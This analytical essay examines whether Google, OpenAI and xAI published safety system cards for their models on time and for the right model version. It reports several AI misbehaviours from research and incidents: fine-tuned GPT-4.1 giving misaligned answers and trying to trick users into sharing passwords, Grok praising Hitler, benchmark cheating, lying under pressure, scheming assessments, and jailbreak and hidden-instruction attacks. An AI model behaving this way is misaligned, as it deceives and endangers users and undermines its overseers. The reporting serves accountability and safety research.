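The charge about timing is weaker than those making it suggest. The pledges set no date for a report, and a lag of 22 days is short enough for Google to say that it kept a promise to publish. The Seoul text does require a risk assessment before deployment, and Google says it completed one. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI's background paper to the letter, claims only that Google violated "the spirit" of that clause. The same clause tells companies to consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate". If deployment means public access, the British institute's testing came too late to be considered beforehand. If it means general availability, Google had 84 days after launch to obtain the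 institute's results, and could say it complied. The definition the lawmakers requested would therefore also determine whether the outside testing came in time.

Publishing a full report for only one release in each model family fits poorly with the White House commitments, in which companies promised reports for *all* new significant releases. To keep that promise for the other releases, a company's shorter cards would need to contain what the commitments list, including safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. Google's card of 16 April named several kinds of test but gave no results for most of them. On 28 April, 34 days after the public began using the model, Google came closer to meeting the list by disclosing that the model showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking.

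Google's silence about its testers is the most serious part of the charge. In paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments, companies promised to explain "how, if at all" outside bodies such as governments help assess their models' risks. When Fortune asked in April whether the British or American institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's statement did not address the question. The 28 April update mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them. PauseAI goes slightly too far in calling this an explicit violation, since paragraph VIII sets no deadline and a company could read it as asking for a general account of its process, not a list for each model. But Google named the testers in August without apparent difficulty, so it is hard to believe that the names were too sensitive to publish in April, and the company does not seem to have claimed that they were.

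### Later Gemini models

Google has published the cards for most of its later releases on time. Google DeepMind lists only the date of each card's latest update, so a card last updated on launch day was public by then.

| Model | Access | Card | Lag from public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Experimental only, later retired | None | No card |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Public on 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
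| Gemini 3 Pro | Public on 18 November 2025 | By 18 November 2025 | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Restricted from 30 September 2026; widely available about two weeks later | By 13 October 2026 | About none |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Restricted from late October 2026 | None by 23 November 2026 | Depends on the date of wider access |

Gemini 3 Pro launched eight months after 2.5 Pro and had a card by launch day. In July 2026 an observer found no comparable report for Gemini 3.5. Google's list already had a card for Gemini 3.5 Flash by then, last updated on 19 May, so the observer can be right only if the complaint concerns a fuller safety report. The word "family" is undefined, so Google could treat 3.5 as part of the Gemini 3 family and publish no new full report, while a critic could consider it a new model because of its new number.

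Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, gave it first to a restricted group, and published its documents by 13 October. The model became widely available at about the same time. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* places the wide release two weeks before 28 October. The card therefore came within 13 days of the start of restricted access, and on time for public access. With the experimental release of 2.5 Pro, Google had opened an unfinished product to everyone before its safety documents were ready. The restricted stage let it give outsiders early access to Argon without doing so again.

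The documents were also far longer. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* counts 14 pages in the model card and 217 in the safety report. He welcomes the amount of detail but finds that the report often concentrates on the wrong details. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing for weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, whereas the first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro did not mention external testers.

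Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, two weeks after Argon's wide release. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon, Google’s new AI model* quotes Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, as saying that the company would release it gradually, as it had Argon. A group of trusted cyber defenders would have access first, followed by more partners in Google's Fairwind Program and then everyone else. He gave no date for the last stage beyond "soon".

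The announcement included safety results. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports Google's claims that Carbon made about half as many unsupported statements as Argon, that its rate of successful cheating on one programming benchmark fell to zero, and that it resisted every attack in an outside test of hidden malicious instructions. According to Hindustan Times, Carbon also scored 54.8% on a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit software flaws, compared with 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra. But 26 days after the announcement, Google's list had no card for Carbon, so outsiders had the favourable figures without a description of the tests that produced them.

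Google can fairly say that the card is not late while access remains restricted. OpenAI was stricter with GPT-6 Astra, publishing its card on the day limited access began. Bankston's objection also applies to Carbon in a new form. Google designed Carbon for software engineering and cybersecurity, two of the uses he had in mind, and says that its safeguards build on Argon's. If Google treats the two models as one family, the 217-page Argon report might be the only full one, even though Argon is weaker at the very tasks for which Google is restricting Carbon.

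## Models classed as not frontier: OpenAI's GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 less than three weeks after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card. OpenAI said it would not publish a card for GPT-4.1 because the model was not advanced enough to need one. Google, by contrast, had called Gemini 2.5 Pro its best model and postponed the card because the model was unfinished.

### The launch

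OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, along with two smaller versions, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. At first it offered them only through its API, not in ChatGPT. The launch post, *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, has an appendix with 28 rows of benchmark scores but gives no safety results. In the post, OpenAI called GPT-4.1 "a leading model for coding" and recommended it for agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

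When TechCrunch asked about the missing safety report, an OpenAI spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" and so would get no separate system card. OpenAI argued that its reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, scored higher. Readers can check this in the launch post, which lists two of those models, o1 and o3-mini, beside GPT-4.1. It also lists GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI planned to withdraw from the API in July because GPT-4.1 did similar work for less money.

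| Benchmark (scores in %) | GPT-4.1 | o1 | o3-mini | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 48.1 | 74.3 | 87.3 | 36.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 66.3 | 75.7 | 77.2 | 69.5 |
| Aider polyglot, "diff" format (editing code) | 52.9 | 61.7 | 60.4 | 44.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 54.6 | 41.0 | 49.3 | 38.0 |
| OpenAI-MRCR, two needles (finding a passage in a long text) | 57.2 | 22.1 | 18.7 | 38.5 |

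OpenAI's argument holds for mathematics and science, where both reasoning models were well ahead, but not for SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-4.1 beat every other OpenAI model in the table. The company left out 23 of the 500 problems because they would not run on its systems, but even if GPT-4.1 had failed all 23, its score would have been 52.1%, still the highest. This matters because software skill is relevant to two of the dangers OpenAI tests for, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. However, SWE-bench tests how well models fix known faults, so a lead on it does not show that GPT-4.1 was better than o1 at attacking software.

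In February, OpenAI said that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model but still published a system card for it. The card included results from tests for harmful answers, jailbreaks, factual errors and bias, along with outside adversarial testing. Two months later, OpenAI said it was not publishing a card for GPT-4.1 because the model was not a frontier model.

### Two meanings of "frontier"

"Frontier" can mean the best model a company has, or the best model anyone has. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with its own reasoning models, so it was using the first meaning.

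GPT-4.1 was behind under the second meaning too. According to figures in The Decoder, it trailed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which OpenAI left out of its comparison, by about 15 points on SWE-bench Verified. heise online's *GPT-4.1 is here* also placed it behind Google's and Anthropic's models on coding benchmarks. For programming, the best evidence that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model was therefore the higher scores of rival models. OpenAI would have found it hard to cite those scores on the day it was promoting GPT-4.1 as a "leading" model for coding.

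Each meaning of "frontier" exempts different models from needing a card. Suppose a company's best model scores 80 overall but only its staff can use it, its public model scores 70, and no rival's model scores above 60. If frontier means the company's own best, the public model needs no card, although it is the strongest model available outside the company. If frontier means the best anywhere, a company that always trails the leaders never has to publish a card, however many people use its products. Later laws mostly use a threshold of computing power instead, which at least does not depend on which models are compared.

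The voluntary pledges do not settle whether OpenAI owed a report on GPT-4.1. If the White House commitments set a fixed bar, OpenAI owed one provided the release was "significant", because GPT-4.1 outperformed GPT-4o, which was stronger than GPT-4. If the bar rises with the industry, OpenAI did not owe one. GPT-4.1 also falls short of the Seoul definition of frontier AI.

OpenAI described its practice more narrowly than the White House wording did. In *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), written for the Paris summit that February, OpenAI said it regularly published system cards "for new frontier AI systems". It listed cards for GPT-4o and o1, but also for the image generator DALL-E 3, the video generator Sora, and Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. In February the phrase evidently covered products that did not lead on general reasoning, so a reader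 of that list would have expected a card for GPT-4.1.

### What the Preparedness Framework required

The second version of OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated 15 April, the day after GPT-4.1 reached the API, so the 2023 version technically governed that release. The second version was in force by the time GPT-4.1 entered ChatGPT in May, and it describes more precisely than the first which models need testing.

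It applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance" of reaching a threshold for dangerous capability that existing safeguards do not already address. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model it plans to release, such as o1 or o3;
- an agent that substantially extends what AI systems can do;
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it;
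- an incremental update or distilled model (a smaller model trained on a larger one's output) with an unexpectedly large gain in ability.

Every covered model goes through automated tests for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and the results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group also decides whether a model is covered when that is unclear. Models that aren't covered are exempt from these requirements. In a footnote, OpenAI adds that a model derived from one below the "High" threshold will ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its abilities have grown significantly.

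This gives OpenAI a reasonable argument about the most severe dangers. It released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April and reported in their system card that the Safety Advisory Group had determined that neither reached "High" in any of the three categories. If GPT-4.1 was weaker than o3 in all three, it could not plausibly have reached "High" either. But OpenAI had published no results for GPT-4.1 in any of the categories, so the public had to trust that it was weaker.

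The argument also covers only part of what a system card contains. The framework addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. A system card normally also covers much smaller and more common harms, such as bad advice to someone in distress or a customer-service bot that a user can talk into misbehaving. How far a model is from the framework's "High" threshold gives little information about these smaller harms.

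OpenAI set a second condition for publication. It promised to release its test results and reasoning "for major deployments", without defining "major". A model could therefore be covered, go through all the tests and still have no public report. The o3 card shows that OpenAI was willing to publish results below "High", at least for its best models.

### Steven Adler's criticism

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told TechCrunch that system cards are the AI industry's main tool for transparency and for describing what safety testing a company did. He acknowledged that they are voluntary, so each company decides whether and when to publish one. His point about the loss of information applies whether or not GPT-4.1 counts as frontier.

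Adler had a separate objection, quoted by CyberScoop, that OpenAI's list of changes to the framework left one out. The 2023 version had committed the company to testing fine-tuned versions of its models, but the new one generally did not. According to Fortune (2025), he was otherwise glad to see the framework updated. He also thought it better for OpenAI to drop a commitment openly than to keep it and not follow it.

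Under OpenAI's new framework, fine-tuned models need no extra tests by default, though OpenAI could point out that the framework treats "enabling finetuning" as a change that may require them. The company's testers adjust their own fine-tuning to the access outsiders will have, and the framework's example is a model with published weights. OpenAI kept GPT-4.1's weights private but let customers fine-tune the model through the API.

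### OpenAI's reply and the Safety Evaluations Hub

On 14 May 2025 OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, although it had said at launch that the model would be available only through the API. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, defended the decision not to publish a system card the same day. He wrote on X that GPT-4.1 introduced no new modalities or ways of interacting with the model and did not surpass o3 in intelligence, so its safety considerations, though substantial, were different from those of frontier models.

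This is a better argument than the one-line answer in April because it gives reasons why a new model might bring few new dangers. But GPT-4.1 could accept up to a million tokens (fragments of words) of input, compared with 128,000 for GPT-4o. Anthropic had shown in 2024 that attackers can weaken a model's refusals by filling a long prompt with examples of harmful answers, so a larger input limit can bring a new danger without a new modality. The argument also includes the word "substantial". If GPT-4.1 raised substantial safety questions of a different kind, OpenAI could have published a card about only those questions.

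It published the Safety Evaluations Hub instead, a web page with safety scores for many of its models, GPT-4.1 among them. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) covers four kinds of test:

- **Disallowed content:** an automatic grader checks whether the model refuses requests that break OpenAI's policies and still answers harmless ones.
- **Jailbreaks:** the model faces prompts written by human testers and an academic set called StrongReject. For StrongReject, the score counts only the most effective 10% of attack techniques for each prompt, so with 30 techniques it would depend on the best three.
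- **Hallucinations:** the model answers factual questions without web access, including 4,000 from a set called SimpleQA, and OpenAI reports how often it is right and how often it makes something up.
- **Instruction hierarchy:** the model receives conflicting orders and should obey OpenAI's over those of the business using the API, and the business's over the user's.

One advantage of the hub over a card is that readers can compare several models on the same test. eWeek reported that scores for conflicts between a business's instructions and a user's ranged from 0.15 to 0.77 across the models listed. At the low end, a customer could override a shop's instructions to its chatbot most of the time. Anyone choosing a model for customer service would otherwise have to look for these scores in several separate cards.

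The hub's four tests cover only part of what OpenAI puts in its system cards. The company told readers to consider the hub alongside those cards, but GPT-4.1 had no card. A card in OpenAI's usual form would have added findings on dangerous capabilities, the results of human testers' attacks on the model, any outside evaluations, and the reasons for releasing it. The hub's scores also appeared 30 days after developers began using GPT-4.1. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* described the hub as a place for ongoing updates, whereas cards describe a model's safety at launch. The hub is a useful supplement, but because it changes over time, it is a poor record of what OpenAI knew on release day.

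### What outside testers found

While OpenAI had published no safety results for GPT-4.1, two outside groups tested it. The first experiments built on February 2025 work by Betley, Tan, Owain Evans and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and did not tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The team named this effect emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, which suggests that the model was learning from the apparent bad intent as well as from the code.

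Evans's group repeated the experiment on GPT-4.1 within days of its release. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk published on 23 April, Evans (2025) reported that the effect was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o. He described the results as unpublished and "hot off the press". The group also saw new behaviour in the fine-tuned GPT-4.1, such as trying to trick a user into sharing a password.

These results come from a model that researchers had deliberately trained on bad examples, and they do not show that GPT-4.1 behaves this way for ordinary users. OpenAI's cards usually report tests of the finished model, so a card might not have included such an experiment. The results do support Adler's complaint about fine-tuning. GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's most capable model, yet the same training damaged it more than it damaged GPT-4o. A footnote that ties new safety measures to gains in ability would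 not have caught the difference.

The second group was SplxAI, a company that tests AI products for security flaws. It ran about 1,000 simulated cases and found that GPT-4.1 went off topic and allowed intentional misuse more often than GPT-4o, according to *Tests Suggest OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Is Less Aligned Than GPT-4o*. SplxAI attributed this to GPT-4.1 following explicit instructions closely but handling vague ones poorly. Telling a model what to do is fairly easy, but the list of things it should not do is much longer, and a business will always leave some out. OpenAI had warned developers at launch that GPT-4.1 "can be more literal" and advised them to write specific prompts. SplxAI sells this kind of testing, so its figures need independent confirmation, but its explanation is consistent with OpenAI's description.

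Better evidence came in August 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini as the OpenAI models tested, and notes that both companies relaxed some external safeguards. The tests therefore do not measure how often a real user would succeed in misusing the models. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much more willing than o3 to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI did not dispute the general finding, replying that it matched the company's own research priorities and that GPT-5, released that month, was significantly better.

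Heidecke had offered o3's greater intelligence as a reason to worry less about GPT-4.1, but this result shows that o3 cooperated less with misuse. Ability still matters, because a weaker model can do less damage when it complies with a harmful request, but it is a poor guide to how often a model will comply.

### Cards for smaller releases

OpenAI later published safety documents for many models that were not its most capable. In October 2025 it released a pair of open models that classify text according to a safety policy. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes tests for disallowed content, jailbreaks and hallucinations. An addendum covered GPT-5.1 the following month. *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) separately covers the faster, everyday version of GPT-5.5, with sections on mental health and prompt injection. By late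 November 2026, the recent entries on OpenAI's safety page included cards for an image generator and an updated voice model.

The closest comparison with GPT-4.1 is OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026), the first card for its voice model. It covers GPT-Live-1 and a smaller version, which became the standard voices of ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that it had not tested the two models for AI self-improvement because they were less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. It had made the same argument about GPT-4.1, but this time it skipped only one set of tests and explained the omission in a published card.

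The rest of that card covers what was new about the product. OpenAI tested the models on real audio from users who had agreed to share it, choosing cases that the previous voice models had handled badly. For the main model, the share of acceptable answers rose from 0.74 to 0.97 on illicit behaviour but fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on emotional reliance, where a user comes to depend on the chatbot. OpenAI said the drop was not statistically significant. Human testers attacked the models in three rounds, the first before any safety training. All of this takes five pages. In April 2025, OpenAI could easily have written a document of that length on GPT-4.1's long inputs, its tendency to follow instructions literally and its behaviour after fine-tuning.

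The classifier for images of child sexual abuse, from November 2026, is even further from the frontier. OpenAI trained and tested it on restricted data from past cases, in partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American non-profit. Its card reports how the rate of missed images changes when a user sets the classifier to raise fewer false alarms. Organisations need this information to decide which images a person should review. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that other makers of such tools publish nothing partly because they fear criticism or legal liability. OpenAI took that risk by publishing the classifier's much lower detection rate for images of Black children.

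## Cards that came weeks later or described another version

A system card can still leave the public uninformed if it arrives long after the product or reports tests of a different model from the one people are using. OpenAI published its GPT-4o card 87 days after launch and its card for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, after 23 days. Some of the tests in its o1 card used an earlier version of the model.

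### GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. In its launch post, *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), it called GPT-4o its new flagship and said that ChatGPT users, including those on the free plan, would begin to get its text and image features that day. Developers could use it through the API immediately. OpenAI published the system card on 8 August.

In the meantime, the public had a few paragraphs on safety and a scorecard with four ratings. OpenAI rated the model Medium for persuasion and Low for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and autonomy (the ability to do things like copy itself or acquire resources without human help). OpenAI said more than 70 outside experts had tested the model. It published no scores behind the ratings, so readers could not tell whether the Medium rating was close to Low or close to High.

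OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published in August, rated the model's persuasion risk as barely Medium. OpenAI had compared the model's political articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers. The AI material was no more persuasive overall but did better in three of twelve cases. On 172 puzzles from hacking competitions, with ten attempts at each, GPT-4o solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. The card also disclosed that the model had, on rare occasions, begun speaking in an imitation of the user's voice.

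OpenAI attributed the wait to the audio features. Its launch post said these brought "novel risks", that it would release them over the following weeks and months, and that a "forthcoming" card would cover all the model's abilities. This is a good reason for holding back the part of the card about voice. Outside testers worked on the model until late June and used the voice mode in the iPhone app in the last phase, so OpenAI could not have described their results in May.

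Voice is a poor reason for holding back the rest of the card. Most of the dangerous-capability tests concerned text and images, and OpenAI had finished a last round of them before launch. The scorecard is dated 8 May, five days before the release. OpenAI could have published the text results with the model and added a voice supplement later, much as it added API safeguards to its GPT-5.5 card in 2026.

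On the page announcing the GPT-4o card, OpenAI wrote that it evaluates new models thoroughly before deploying them. That may be true of its own tests, but the card's two independent evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, did their work after the text version was public, so their findings could not have affected the decision to release it. METR gave the model 86 long tasks in areas such as software and cybersecurity and found no significant increase in ability over GPT-4. Apollo thought GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, which means gaming its overseers to reach a goal.

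Stein-Perlman (2024) welcomed the card the next day with the words "At last" in *GPT-4o System Card*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He thought the hacking tests were well designed, but suspected that better tools around the model might have raised its scores, and he wanted OpenAI to release at least a small sample of the tasks. For three months, outsiders had had only the four ratings, which gave too little detail for this kind of criticism.

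### Deep research

OpenAI launched deep research on 2 February 2025. *Introducing deep research* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a tool that does in tens of minutes what would take a person many hours, and lists it as "Available to Pro users today, Plus and Team next". OpenAI published the system card on 25 February, the day it extended the tool to Plus subscribers. Plus cost $20 a month and included ten queries, while Pro cost $200 and included 120 (Willison, *25th February 2025*, 2025).

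OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) reported more serious findings than GPT-4o's card. OpenAI rated the tool Medium in all four risk categories, and it had never before given a model that rating for cybersecurity. Without web access, and with 12 attempts at each puzzle, the launched version solved 47% of the professional-level hacking puzzles. GPT-4o had solved 1%, but the comparison is rough because OpenAI had since updated some of the puzzles and allowed more attempts.

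OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Reaching that point would have meant a High rating, and under the framework then in force the company could not deploy a model that was still High after safeguards. The launched version reliably refused detailed questions about making such weapons. OpenAI also urged others to prepare, for example by improving the physical security of dangerous materials. People who run laboratories, who had more use for this advice than ChatGPT subscribers did, also had to wait for the card to get it.

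The rest of the card dealt with risks specific to a tool that reads the web. One outside tester used deep research to find the social media and communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence. OpenAI also tested whether the tool would disclose personal data. On 55 hand-written cases, the tool followed the company's privacy policy 69% of the time without added protections and 96% with them.

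The card says that OpenAI completed its safety testing and governance reviews before giving Pro users access, and then "took the time before broadening the release" to do more manual and automated testing. That explains why Plus subscribers had to wait for the tool, but not why Pro subscribers had no card, since OpenAI could have published its existing results on 2 February and added the rest three weeks later. That same week, it published a card for GPT-4.5 on launch day, although it called that model a "research preview".

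Nolan and Kahn cited the deep research card as an earlier example of the problem they reported at Google. Kevin Bankston, the governance adviser who criticised Google's reporting policy, told them that such delays were "particularly disappointing" because the companies had volunteered to publish. He thought companies that could not keep even these basic promises were releasing models too quickly. The deep research card's delay was almost the same as the 22 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it is equally hard to call a breach because the pledges set no date.

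Deep research ran on an early version of o3, which OpenAI did not release under its own name until 16 April 2025, when it published the o3 card (OpenAI, 2025). To its credit, OpenAI gave deep research a separate card. If only named models needed cards, the o3 card would have been on time even though the public had been using a form of o3 for 73 days.

### Whether a $200 subscription is a public release

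The lag for deep research is 23 days if Pro subscribers count as the public, and zero if they do not.

| | GPT-4o | Deep research |
|---|---|---|
| First access | 13 May 2024 | 2 February 2025 |
| Who had it before the card | Free and paying ChatGPT users, API developers | Pro subscribers at $200 a month |
| Card | 8 August 2024 | 25 February 2025 |
| Lag if Pro counts as public | 87 days | 23 days |
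| Lag if Pro does not count | 87 days | 0 days |
| Highest risk rating | Medium (persuasion only) | Medium (all four categories) |

A high price does reduce some risks. With fewer people using the product, fewer are misled by its mistakes, and the company has fewer users to monitor for abuse. If the main danger of deep research had been wrong answers in its reports, starting with a few heavy users would have been a sensible way to find the faults.

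But the 23-day figure, which counts from the Pro launch, is fairer. The $200 price limited access to people who could pay it, and OpenAI did not vet them as it later vetted the first organisations to use GPT-6 Astra. The price is unlikely to deter someone planning a serious crime. A small customer base does little to protect people who are not customers, such as a private individual whose address and habits a subscriber asks deep research to collect. OpenAI's wording also supports counting the Pro launch, since it labelled the launch post "Release" and wrote in the card of "broadening" the release, which implies that it had already happened.

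### The o1 card

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. A company may keep improving the model while testers work on an older checkpoint, so a card published on launch day can describe a version that the public never uses.

OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 with a system card in December 2024. The name had already caused confusion in September, when OpenAI published an "o1" card alongside two weaker models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Dylan Patel, a technology analyst, noticed that the new o1 scored worse than o1-preview on several of OpenAI's own tests, and suspected that the company had weakened it to make it more usable. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the company had run some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint, which was worse at following instructions. He said the released o1 was better than the preview "in every meaningful way".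 He was not sure why OpenAI had not explained this better.

In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz collected these exchanges and objected that OpenAI had presented results from a substantially weaker model as o1's. He could not tell whether any of the tests covered o1 pro, a stronger version released at the same time. He sent OpenAI a draft and a list of questions on 11 December, and two days later he had received no substantive answer.

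Mowshowitz claimed more in his title than he could show. Roon confirmed only that some tests, mainly those for dangerous capabilities, used the older checkpoint. Mowshowitz inferred from weak scores that the tests for harmful answers did too, and said he was unsure about some of the work by human testers. He assumed that METR had tested the full o1. Still, readers learned only from an employee's social media posts that parts of the card described another version.

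### Why earlier results may not carry over

Roon defended OpenAI by saying that it runs these tests to certify that a model is not dangerous, not to show off its best scores. He added that progress was so fast that the company had to write more cards. But to certify safety, OpenAI needs an upper limit on what the model can do. By Roon's own account, the released model was better than the checkpoint tested, so the test results put that limit too low.

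The gap between the tested and released versions can be large even when the later training looks minor. METR judged that around 70% of o1's failures in its tests were probably spurious, including cases where the model misused its tools. Suppose a checkpoint completes 30% of its tasks and 70% of its failures are spurious. If further training in following instructions turned half of those spurious failures into successes, the score would rise to 54.5%, although the model had learned nothing new about hacking or biology.

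Safety behaviour changes between versions too. The GPT-4o card reports scores for both an early version and the deployed one. The early version refused 83% of the requests to identify people by voice that it should have refused, and the deployed version refused 98%. On questions about a speaker's personal traits, correct behaviour rose from 60% to 84%. OpenAI had trained the model for these improvements, but training with a different aim can lower safety scores. Updates to a model already in use, such as the later updates to GPT-4o, can make its card out of date in the same way.

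Old results are still useful when a model scored far below a threshold and changed little afterwards. OpenAI rated o1 Low for cybersecurity and autonomy, and Medium for persuasion and for weapons. Mowshowitz would not have been surprised if the released version belonged in Medium for more categories, but a High rating, the lowest that would have blocked the launch, would have surprised him. So OpenAI probably did not release a model that its own rules should have stopped. If a model were closer to the threshold, relying on old results could lead a company to do so.

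### How cards identify the version tested

Nearly three months after o1, OpenAI (2025) was more explicit in its GPT-4.5 card about which versions it had tested. It said it had run automated dangerous-capability tests throughout training, on early checkpoints, and again on the launched model. The final run closed most of the gap that o1 had exposed, but only for automated tests. METR had access to an earlier checkpoint for seven days, so its estimate that GPT-4.5 could complete half of tasks lasting about 30 minutes applies to that version. OpenAI also warned that scores for the model in use "may vary slightly" because of system updates and other factors, but did not say by how much.

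In the same card, METR argued that tests on a finished model support only limited assurances, and that it may be important to test during development and to check whether a model is deliberately underperforming. It did not object to testing before training was complete. A developer that takes both concerns seriously would test early and then repeat the most important tests on the version it releases.

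OpenAI's deep research card names the two versions used in its dangerous-capability tests, a research-only model without the full safety training and "the final launched deep research model", and gives separate results for each. The distinction mattered because hidden instructions in images altered a location in the research model's answers in five of 27 attempts, compared with one of 38 for the launched model.

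A system card may need to specify more than the right model, because the software and settings around the model also affect the results, as Simula found with Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

OpenAI now also marks the cards of retired models. Its web page for the o3 and o4-mini card has a notice that the system is no longer in production, with a link to the current one. But the page dates the card 1 March 2024, more than 13 months before either model came out, so using that date gives the wrong lag between launch and card. The PDF has the correct date, 16 April 2025.

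## Launches with no published safety tests: Grok 4 and later xAI models

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no system card and gave no reason. It could not easily have borrowed Google's excuse or OpenAI's, because it was selling Grok 4 as a finished product and as the best model in the world. The card came 42 days later. xAI has published cards for most of its major models since then, some on launch day and some after a delay.

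### The Grok 4 launch

In a demonstration, Musk called Grok 4 "smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously" and later "better than Ph.D. level", according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). Anyone could use the model for $30 a month, or a stronger version for $300. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* notes that xAI had published no card and had given only broad outlines of how it built the model, such as a more than tenfold increase in training compute.

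The day before the launch, an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler on X, Musk's social network, and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said the bot had been "too eager to please", but nobody mentioned the episode in the demonstration. xAI later apologised and blamed the model's standing instructions. Willison (2025) had already pointed out, the day after launch, that Grok 4 had no card. He also reported an objection to xAI's explanation from another programmer, Ian Bicking, who argued that a small change of instructions does not turn other companies' models into Nazis, so xAI must have been more careless about the model itself. A card with results for the model both with and without its standing instructions would have helped to settle whether the instructions or the model was at fault.

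### Criticism from rivals, and one reply

Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, wrote on X that he appreciated xAI's scientists and engineers but that "the way safety was handled is completely irresponsible". His main complaint was that without a system card, nobody outside xAI could tell what safety training Grok 4 had received. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless". He wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for extra safeguards (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

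Both men work for xAI's competitors, and Barak's employer had refused to publish a card for GPT-4.1 three months earlier. But anyone could confirm their central claim, that xAI had published no card, by looking for one. Fortune asked xAI whether a card existed or would be published, and the company did not respond.

The one reply came from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety and advises xAI. He disputed the claim that xAI had done no safety testing and wrote on X that it had run "dangerous capability evals", but he gave no results. Hendrycks co-authored four of the tests that xAI later reported, so he was probably well informed, but he did not answer any of Marks's questions.

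### What outsiders found in the released model

Within days, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions, including questions about Israel and Palestine. They shared only a handful of examples, which don't show how often this happened because people tend to share striking ones. But Nolan also quotes xAI confirming that when a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion but that xAI had made it, and looked up what xAI or Musk had said. When asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme. xAI changed the model's instructions and published the new wording.

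Simple questions were enough to expose both faults. Hendrycks had mentioned only tests for dangerous capabilities, which would not have caught either of them.

Microsoft, which sells access to Grok 4 through its Azure cloud service, ran a more systematic comparison and found the model "less aligned" than the others it had evaluated and offered in the same part of Azure. Grok 4 had a higher risk of harmful output and scored lower on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. Microsoft's *Grok 4* gives no scores with this finding and does not name the other models, so readers cannot judge the size of the gap. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, but it also had a commercial reason to praise a model it was selling, which makes the warning more credible.

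### The card of 20 August 2025

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August and has seven pages before the references. The date is that of the last update, so an earlier version is possible, but AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, written about two weeks after publication, calls it xAI's first model card. AI Lab Watch is a watchdog run by Zach Stein-Perlman, who had also reviewed the GPT-4o card.

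xAI reported separate results for the API and for the consumer version, which it calls Grok 4 Web. A dash means that it gave no figure.

| Test | What it measures | API | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Harmful requests that the model answers | 0% | 0% |
| Refusals with a user jailbreak | The same, when the user tries to get round the safeguards | 0% | 1% |
| AgentHarm | Harmful multi-step tasks that the model agrees to carry out | 14% | – |
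| MASK | Questions on which the model lies under pressure | 43% | – |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Laboratory troubleshooting (human experts: 22.1%) | 60% | 71% |
| BioLP-Bench | Finding mistakes in biological protocols (human experts: 38.4%) | 47% | 44% |
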